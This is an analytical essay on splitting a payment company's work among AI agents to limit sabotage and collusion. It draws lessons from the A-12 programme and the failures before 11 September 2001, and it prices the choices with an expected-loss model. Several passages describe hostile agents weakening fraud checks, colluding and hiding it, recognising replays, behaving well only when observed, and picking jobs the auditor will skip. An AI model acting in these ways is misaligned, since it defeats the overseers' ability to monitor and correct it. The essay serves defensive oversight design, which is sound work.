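The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the US Navy planned to fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, which had to pay any costs above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The A-12 was a *special access programme*, which restricts who may see its documents more tightly than ordinary classified work does.

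The secrecy around the A-12, an aircraft meant to evade radar, protected its design but also shut out a Pentagon office that estimated the final cost of large defence contracts. Abba (2026), a former member of that office, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it often spotted problems before the armed services reported them, but couldn't carry out its routine review of the A-12.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy sent the contractors' monthly cost reports every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which kept them under special access rules. The Office's own analysts first got access on 26 March 1990, more than two years into the contract, because the Secretary had ordered a review of several aircraft programmes. Gary Christle, who led the analysts, compared the reports with figures from earlier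 aircraft at the same stage of development. Within a day or two he reported that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

Secrecy also hindered reviewers who had access. In January 1990 another Pentagon cost group visited General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth and had to leave its notes with the company for a security check. One set went missing, and the company concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that gives a contractor control over its overseers' notes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) adds that officials abandoned the standard reporting procedures and passed on information orally, which left less to review later.

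### Warnings that had no effect

Keeping the analysts out explains only part of the failure, because people with access had already predicted smaller overruns.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Predicted overrun | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million | The programme manager reported a lower estimate |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon Comptroller's staff | $500 million | The draft was withdrawn after the Navy Secretary and the acquisition chief disagreed with it |
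| March 1990 | Christle | At least $1 billion | The acquisition chief relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors |

The acquisition chief, John Betti, told investigators that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Navy officials found Christle's presentation compelling but also noted that he had only just seen the data. The two years without access had therefore also made his findings easier to dismiss. The Inspector General faulted Betti for accepting general assurances without insisting that the Navy or the contractors find an error in the analysis.

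The Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, heard the $1 billion estimate at a briefing on 5 April, but three weeks later he announced that the programme would continue. On 31 May the Navy ordered six production aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, after Cheney refused to rescue it. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

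The Navy's own inquiry concluded that existing controls could have revealed the trouble if officials had used them properly. Abba reports that one admiral suppressed bad cost figures so they wouldn't distract a senior official from approving the next stage. Managers had ignored two earlier warnings from people with access, so they might also have ignored Christle if he had warned them sooner. His office also had less influence before September 1989, when it moved into the acquisition department and managers there began to demand its analyses. The compartment delayed the discovery of the overrun, but it is uncertain how much money an earlier discovery would have saved.

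Other programmes besides the A-12 were also hard to audit. Phillips and Sapp (1989), in *Special Access Programs*, examined about 30 secret purchases for GAO and found that auditors had trouble getting access for their staff in time. Secrecy also kept the Pentagon's usual security inspectors out of a growing number of contracts, from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. Over roughly the same period, the number of agencies auditing or inspecting special access programmes grew from two to eight. But the additional auditors did not help the A-12 while the office that could spot its overrun in two days still had no access.

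### Intelligence before 11 September 2001

American intelligence agencies had good reasons to keep information from one another before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sharing a secret widely can expose its source. "The wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators was meant to stop prosecutors from using intelligence surveillance to get round the stricter rules for criminal cases.

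*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes the threat reports that reached officials in 2001 as "frequent but fragmentary". According to Fox News's summary of the failures the Commission listed, the CIA had linked two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to al-Qaeda, but the government didn't put them on a watch list until late August 2001. Officials also failed to share information that connected al-Mihdhar with people involved in the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000. The government lost track of both men inside the United States and didn't take adequate steps to find them in time.

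Denied access seems too simple an explanation for this failure to share information. In 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the failure on Justice Department memoranda from 1995 that dealt with the wall. The Commission's staff called this an erroneous oversimplification in a study that remained unpublished until 2009 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2009).

*How to Do It*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, argues that phrases such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" describe symptoms of the problem, not its cause. In each missed opportunity the Commission examined, nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and follow them up. The agencies sometimes cooperated, but when agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help, so it is unlikely to receive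 facts it doesn't know to ask for.

The same agencies had managed with much less integration during the Cold War. To count Soviet tanks and missiles, each agency could collect its own information and send the others a finished report. But a small group of plotters who cross borders leaves traces with several agencies, and these may mean little until someone combines them. An operator can have the same problem if it divides its records to suit one list of harms and then faces a different one.

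Removing the barriers was not enough to solve the problem. After the attacks, officials circulated almost every reported threat, however doubtful, even to the President. Four major units analysed terrorism, and they drew on the same small pool of experts. The Commission recommended a single centre that would combine all the intelligence and plan the response, but leave other agencies to carry it out. It acknowledged that such a centre might concentrate too much power. The payment company takes a similar risk when it lets one auditor read all three agents' records.

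The case doesn't prove that a joint record would have prevented the attacks. The Commission knew in hindsight which names mattered, while an analyst in 2001 had to pick them out from a great many other reports.

### Locked records and unjoined records

An operator needs to know which of these two problems it has, because the remedies are different. The evidence about the A-12's costs was already in one place, so letting a competent analyst read it was enough to reveal the overrun. Before the September 2001 attacks, the evidence was spread among agencies, and more access without anyone in charge would mainly have given each agency more to read. OpenAI's first message board was closer to the second case, because staff members had each seen part of the problem.

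The payment company can test for both problems. On an ordinary day, it can ask its auditor to open the complete records of all three agents for a job chosen at random. If a password, a missing file or a manager's permission delays the auditor, the company has found a barrier before an urgent investigation runs into it. The invented plots planted in old records test for the other problem. An auditor who can open everything and still misses them needs more time, better tools or a clearer assignment.

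In the A-12 case, Christle's warning reached the right people, and they set it aside. The company could therefore also decide in advance who has to respond to a warning, and require anyone who rejects it to identify the mistake in it.

### What is easier with AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods people use against collusion into five groups: penalties, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring, market rules and governance. It then discusses how each would work for AI agents. The survey includes no experiments of its own, so its proposals are mostly untested.

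AI agents are much easier to record than people. Navy officials could avoid leaving a record by talking to each other, but a recorder can copy everything an agent sends through its tools. The auditor can also replay events involving agents under different conditions. This is impossible with people, so no one can test whether Betti would have listened in April 1990 to an analyst who had worked on the A-12 from the start.

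Suppose the checking agent weakens the fraud check shortly after a message from the release agent. The company can restore the checking agent's earlier context and run it 100 times with the message and 100 times without. If the agent weakens the check 60 times with the message and 5 times without, the message almost certainly contributed. If the numbers are about the same, the company should look for another cause. The test requires the same version of the model and a complete copy of the context. A hostile agent that recognises the replay may also behave differently.

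AI auditors also avoid some of the problems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had. The government couldn't quickly train more linguists and analysts, but an operator can start as many copies of an auditing model as it can afford. However, the copies will tend to miss the same things. An operator also has less reason than the Navy had to keep an auditor out if the auditor starts afresh on each job, because it won't remember the secrets as a person would.

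Some human institutions use compartments that help the overseer. In an open auction, bidders can signal to one another and see at once when a partner breaks an agreement to keep the price down. In a sealed-bid auction they can't, but the auctioneer still receives every bid. The European Commission applied similar reasoning when it got container shipping companies to stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a different but partly overlapping view of the situation. An agent that sees its partner do something unexpected then can't tell whether the partner has broken their agreement or is just working from different information.

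The payment company's split resembles a sealed-bid auction if the agents can't see one another's facts but the auditor can see them all. The A-12's compartment separated the people working on the aircraft from the cost analysts. The survey warns that structural measures can also backfire for AI agents by scattering the evidence until monitoring becomes too expensive or by leaving an agent with no way to report collusion.

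### What is harder with AI agents

Human cartels often break up because each member is afraid that another will confess first. The truck manufacturer MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members paid a total of €2.93 billion. Rewarding the first to confess is much less promising for AI agents. A developer can reset an agent or alter it slightly, after which its record of misconduct may no longer count against it. An agent may also have learned to collude without having anything that corresponds to knowing it is colluding. Compartments make confession even less likely, because an agent that sees only a fragment of a plan may have nothing to confess.

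Penalties can work when misconduct is easy to measure. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude. Collusion fell almost to zero when the researchers added a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. A plan divided among the payment company's agents has no similar measure on which to base a penalty.

Regulators often rotate staff so that nobody gets too close to the firms they inspect, and an operator can likewise change its auditing model from time to time. Rotation can deprive a human office of experience like that of Christle, who had worked in his office since 1975 and found the A-12 overrun by comparing the A-12 with earlier aircraft. A new AI auditor can start with the records of every earlier job, although it still has to recognise which are relevant.

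High volumes of activity make full records much less useful. The survey contrasts human oversight of perhaps thousands of transactions with AI systems that may have millions of interactions a day.

Identical agents also make the evidence harder to interpret. If two accountants in different offices make the same unusual change on the same day, an investigator will suspect that they talked, but copies of one model can make the same change without communicating. The payment company could test for this by rerunning both agents with every known channel between them closed. If their changes still match, the agents probably didn't need to communicate, and punishing them for conspiracy or tightening their compartments would not fix the cause.

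## Working out whether the split is worth its cost

Compartments can protect a company but also slow its work and hide evidence from its auditors. To find out whether the protection is worth these drawbacks, the payment company can estimate each effect in money and compare the totals with and without the split.

### The comparison for one job

The *expected loss* from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 is an expected loss of $10,000, which is about what the company would lose per job, averaged over a very large number of jobs. The figures below are invented and cover a single job, the change to the payment software.

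| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm if a plan succeeds | $1,000,000 |
| p | Chance that an agent with the whole task attempts sabotage | 0.01 |
| c | Share of those attempts that inspection stops in time | 60% |
| r | Share of lone sabotage that is still possible after the split | 20% |
| c′ | Share of the remaining lone sabotage that inspection stops | 50% |
| q | Chance that the agents attempt collusion after the split | 0.002 |
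| d | Share of collusion that per-agent inspection stops | 10% |
| g | Share of collusion that a group-level audit stops | 70% |
| U | Lost usefulness from splitting the work | $500 |
| A | Price of the group-level audit | $900 |

If one agent does the whole job, the expected loss is

C₀ = p(1 − c)H = 0.01 × 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $4,000

If the company splits the job and inspects each agent by itself, the cost is

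C₁ = pr(1 − c′)H + q(1 − d)H + U = $1,000 + $1,800 + $500 = $3,300

Adding the group-level audit changes this to

C₂ = pr(1 − c′)H + q(1 − g)H + U + A = $1,000 + $600 + $500 + $900 = $3,000

The split reduces the loss from lone sabotage by $3,000 but adds $2,300 in losses from collusion and reduced usefulness, so the company gains only $700. The audit reduces the loss from collusion by q(g − d)H, or $1,200, so it is worth buying at any price below $1,200.

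### Where the answer changes

The result depends heavily on q, the chance of collusion.

| Chance of collusion | No split | Split | Split with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,700 |
| 0.002 | $4,000 | $3,300 | $3,000 |
| 0.005 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $3,900 |
| 0.010 | $4,000 | $10,500 | $5,400 |

At 0.005 the unaudited split costs more than leaving the job with one agent, and the audited split is only $100 cheaper. To find where the unaudited split stops paying, set C₁ equal to C₀ and solve for q:

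q = [p(1 − c)H − pr(1 − c′)H − U] / [(1 − d)H] = $2,500 / $900,000 ≈ 0.0028

The same method gives a threshold of about 0.0053 for the audited split, and the audit is worth buying once q is above 0.0015. With these numbers, the company should split the job without an audit when q is below 0.0015, split it with an audit when q is between 0.0015 and 0.0053, and keep the job whole when q is higher.

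Running three copies of one model could easily raise q above these limits, because in the extreme case all three are hostile 1% of the time. For q to stay below 0.0028, the compartments would have to stop at least 72% of hostile groups from attempting anything. With the audit, stopping 47% would be enough.

The comparison also slightly favors the split, because only the split gets an extra $900 of auditing. If the company spent that $900 on inspecting the single agent more closely and stopped 80% of its sabotage instead of 60%, the total would be $2,900, slightly less than for the audited split.

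### Comparing the model with published ones

Accountants have tried to value internal controls mathematically since at least 1973, when Cushing published *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*. In *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives*, Jones (1996) models almost the same choice as the payment company's. A firm separates duties to reduce errors and fraud, and an employee who wants to steal must decide whether to ask colleagues for help. The colleagues weigh what they would gain against the penalties, and any who refuse must decide whether to report the request.

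Jones found that making collusion more expensive can increase the amount that employees steal, presumably because a thief who has to pay accomplices must steal more to make the theft worthwhile. Jones also found that separating duties was more likely than not to be uneconomical if the firm had to hire extra staff. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* similarly concluded that when employees can collude easily, internal controls reduce the combined payments to the firm and its staff, even though they increase output.

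These results support the basic form of the payment model, in which a split that is worthwhile when collusion is rare stops being worthwhile when it is common. But these results and fraud statistics both cast doubt on the model's use of the same H throughout. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found a median loss of $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did.

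That ratio of almost six to one could count for or against the split. If colluding agents do six times as much harm as the single agent would have done, the audited split costs about $5,900 and the company shouldn't split the job. But many of the lone thieves probably worked in firms that already limited what one person could reach, so the ratio may instead mean that a lone agent can do only a sixth as much harm after the split. In that case, the unaudited split costs about $2,500 and looks better than before. The second interpretation fits the payment example better, because the single agent already knows all three facts and can do the full damage alone. The study can't show which interpretation is right, since bigger frauds may need more people.

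Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the study, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The investigators found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that had reported the others, so a company shouldn't use the catch rate for human fraud to estimate how often it would catch misconduct by AI agents.

The payment model also assumes that the auditor is honest. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows how much that assumption can matter. Suppose a factory gains $1,000 by dumping waste, and the environment agency discovers one false inspection report in ten and dismisses the inspector responsible. If nobody offers bribes, the inspector has no reason to lie and the agency can pay any wage. But a factory that can offer bribes only has to compensate the inspector for a one-in-ten chance of losing the wage. The agency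 must then pay a wage of at least $10,000 for the bribe to cost the factory as much as it gains from dumping.

In the simplest version of the model, randomizing the inspector's wage and keeping it secret from the factory can more than halve the cost of deterring crime, because the factory no longer knows how large a bribe to offer. In other versions, the secrecy makes things worse. An AI auditor has no wage to lose, but the payment company can still allow for dishonesty by lowering g. If the auditor went along with half the plots it would otherwise stop, g would fall to 35% and the audit would save only $500, much less than it costs.

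### Which numbers the company can find out

The company can measure U by running some jobs both ways and comparing the time, quality and computing costs. It can measure A in a pilot. (The Hugging Face investigation used roughly $308 of model time per transcript, so three transcripts of that length would cost about $924.)

Even these measurements are imprecise. Jing's system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%. If each refusal cost the company $4,500 in delays, U could be anywhere from about $230 to $1,000. Even at $1,000, both versions of the split would still cost less than $4,000.

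Audits also produce false alarms, and their cost belongs in A. Suppose the audit wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs and each false alarm delays a release, which costs $10,000. That adds about $500 per job and raises the cost of the audit to $1,400, more than the $1,200 the audit saves.

The invented plots planted in old records give an estimate of the catch rates. If the audit finds 14 out of 20, its estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. The audit has to catch more than 55% to be worth $900, so 20 plots aren't enough to decide. If it finds 70 out of 100, the interval starts at about 60%, so the audit is worth the money across the whole interval. These estimates apply only to plots like the ones the company invented.

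Some of the other numbers can only be bounded. H is at most the amount that could pass through the exempted payments before the company's routine review, plus any fines and repairs. The rehearsals with random release dates give a rough lower bound on r, because they show how often an agent can guess what it hasn't been told.

A long run of jobs with no detected collusion puts an upper limit on q, but only if the company would notice collusion when it happened. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.0028, the company would need about 1,080 such jobs if it could detect every attempt, about 1,540 with an audit that detects 70% of attempts, and about 10,800 with per-agent inspection, which detects 10%. None of these tests would work on agents that behave well only while they are observed.

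Nobody knows the value of q for a model that hides its intentions, or how well any audit would do against agents that are really trying to collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* still lists methods for detecting collusion as research the foundation wants to fund. Fraud examiners face a similar problem. ACFE says the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable because fraudsters conceal it.

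Counting alarms doesn't solve this problem. Ortner and Chassang show that a new policy can reduce reported crime while actual crime rises. For example, if q is 0.002 and the audit catches 70%, the company will see 1.4 cases of collusion in every thousand jobs. If the agents become better at hiding, so that q rises to 0.005 and the catch rate falls to 10%, it will see only 0.5. A manager who sees that drop will probably think the split is working.

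### A saboteur that reacts

Each expected loss in the model is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used a similar calculation for terrorism, and Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that it could be a poor guide to spending on defences. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explained that the three quantities depend on one another when the adversary is intelligent. Terrorists look for valuable, weakly defended targets, so strengthening one target changes the chance of an attack on another.

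*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would save 900,000 lives if that attack succeeded, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever attack succeeded. Under a conventional analysis, the defender should protect only against B because it looks more promising to the attacker.

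But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker will choose B. Otherwise, it will try A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Protecting against both saves 576,000, because it also helps in the 12% of cases where B wouldn't work and A succeeds. The defender's original probabilities were correct but didn't account for what the attacker could learn.

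The payment company could make the same mistake with its audit. An audit could catch 70% of collusion either by having a 70% chance of recognising any given plot, or by reading 70% of the jobs and recognising every plot in them. The two are equivalent if the agents don't know which jobs will be read. If they can tell which jobs the auditor will skip, they can wait for one of those. The second kind of audit then catches nothing, and the audited split costs $4,400, which is more than not splitting at all. The auditor can remove this advantage by choosing which jobs to read after the work is finished.

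The agents' reaction can also help the company. If knowing about the audit deters half of those that would have colluded, q falls to 0.001 and the total falls from $3,000 to $2,700. The National Research Council noted both effects. Ignoring an attacker's ability to switch plans makes defences look too effective, and ignoring deterrence makes them look too weak.

It is unclear how much an AI agent would react this way. A model that weakens any fraud check it sees because of a habit learned in training is more like an earthquake than a terrorist, so fixed probabilities suit it fairly well. A model that plans around its overseers needs a different kind of analysis. The Council recommended exploring game theory for such cases, but acknowledged that the method was not yet ready for realistically complex problems and that experts disagreed about when ordinary probabilities were good enough.

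Brown and Cox suggest a simpler method that the company could use now. The company would choose a range for q instead of one value, then pick the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. If q is between 0.001 and 0.005, the worst cases are $4,000 without a split, $6,000 with an unaudited split and $3,900 with an audited one, so the company should split and audit. If q could be as high as 0.01, the worst case for the audited split rises to $5,400, and using one agent is safer. The company would still have to justify the top of its range, because the choice can depend on it.

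### Very large harms

Expected cost is easiest to justify when a company faces the same moderate risk many times and can afford the occasional loss. A 0.2% chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $2 million. A company worth $50 million could survive losing $2 million, but a $1 billion loss would put it out of business before its losses could average out.

The model also becomes less informative as H grows, because the choice comes to depend almost entirely on how p compares with q, and these are among the hardest inputs to learn. When H is $1 billion, the $500 for lost usefulness and the $900 for the audit are negligible. With the same catch rates, the unaudited split is then better than one agent if q is less than a third of p, and the audited split is better than one agent if q is less than p.

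Even H is rarely a single number. In the ACFE study, the median fraud cost $104,000 but the average was $1,457,000, because a few cases were very large. A company that used its median loss as H could underestimate its expected loss by a factor of 14.

Very small probabilities raise another difficulty, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss in connection with global catastrophes. A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the disaster and W means that the argument is sound, then

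P(X) = P(X | W)P(W) + P(X | not W)P(not W)

Suppose an engineer calculates that three isolated agents have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong because somebody overlooked a channel. If the overlooked channel would raise the chance of disaster to one in a hundred, the overall probability is about 11 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would be a waste of effort. The company would do better to look for the missing channel or limit the damage a successful plan could do, for example by capping how much money can pass through the new version on its first day.

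### A checklist for a proposed split

Someone judging a split can ask the people proposing it:

- Which harms should it prevent, and which facts would an agent need to cause each one?
- How often do fresh copies of the model guess the facts that the split withholds?
- Who sees the whole task, and why does the company trust them?
- Did facts planted in one compartment turn up in another, and did the test cover shared storage, memory and timing?
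- Can an auditor open all the agents' records for one job today, and who has to act on a warning?
- How many invented plots did the audit find, how many did it miss, and could the agents tell which jobs it would read?
- How likely would collusion have to be for the split to stop paying, and what evidence is there that it is less likely than that?
- What would the same money achieve if the company spent it on inspecting a single agent?
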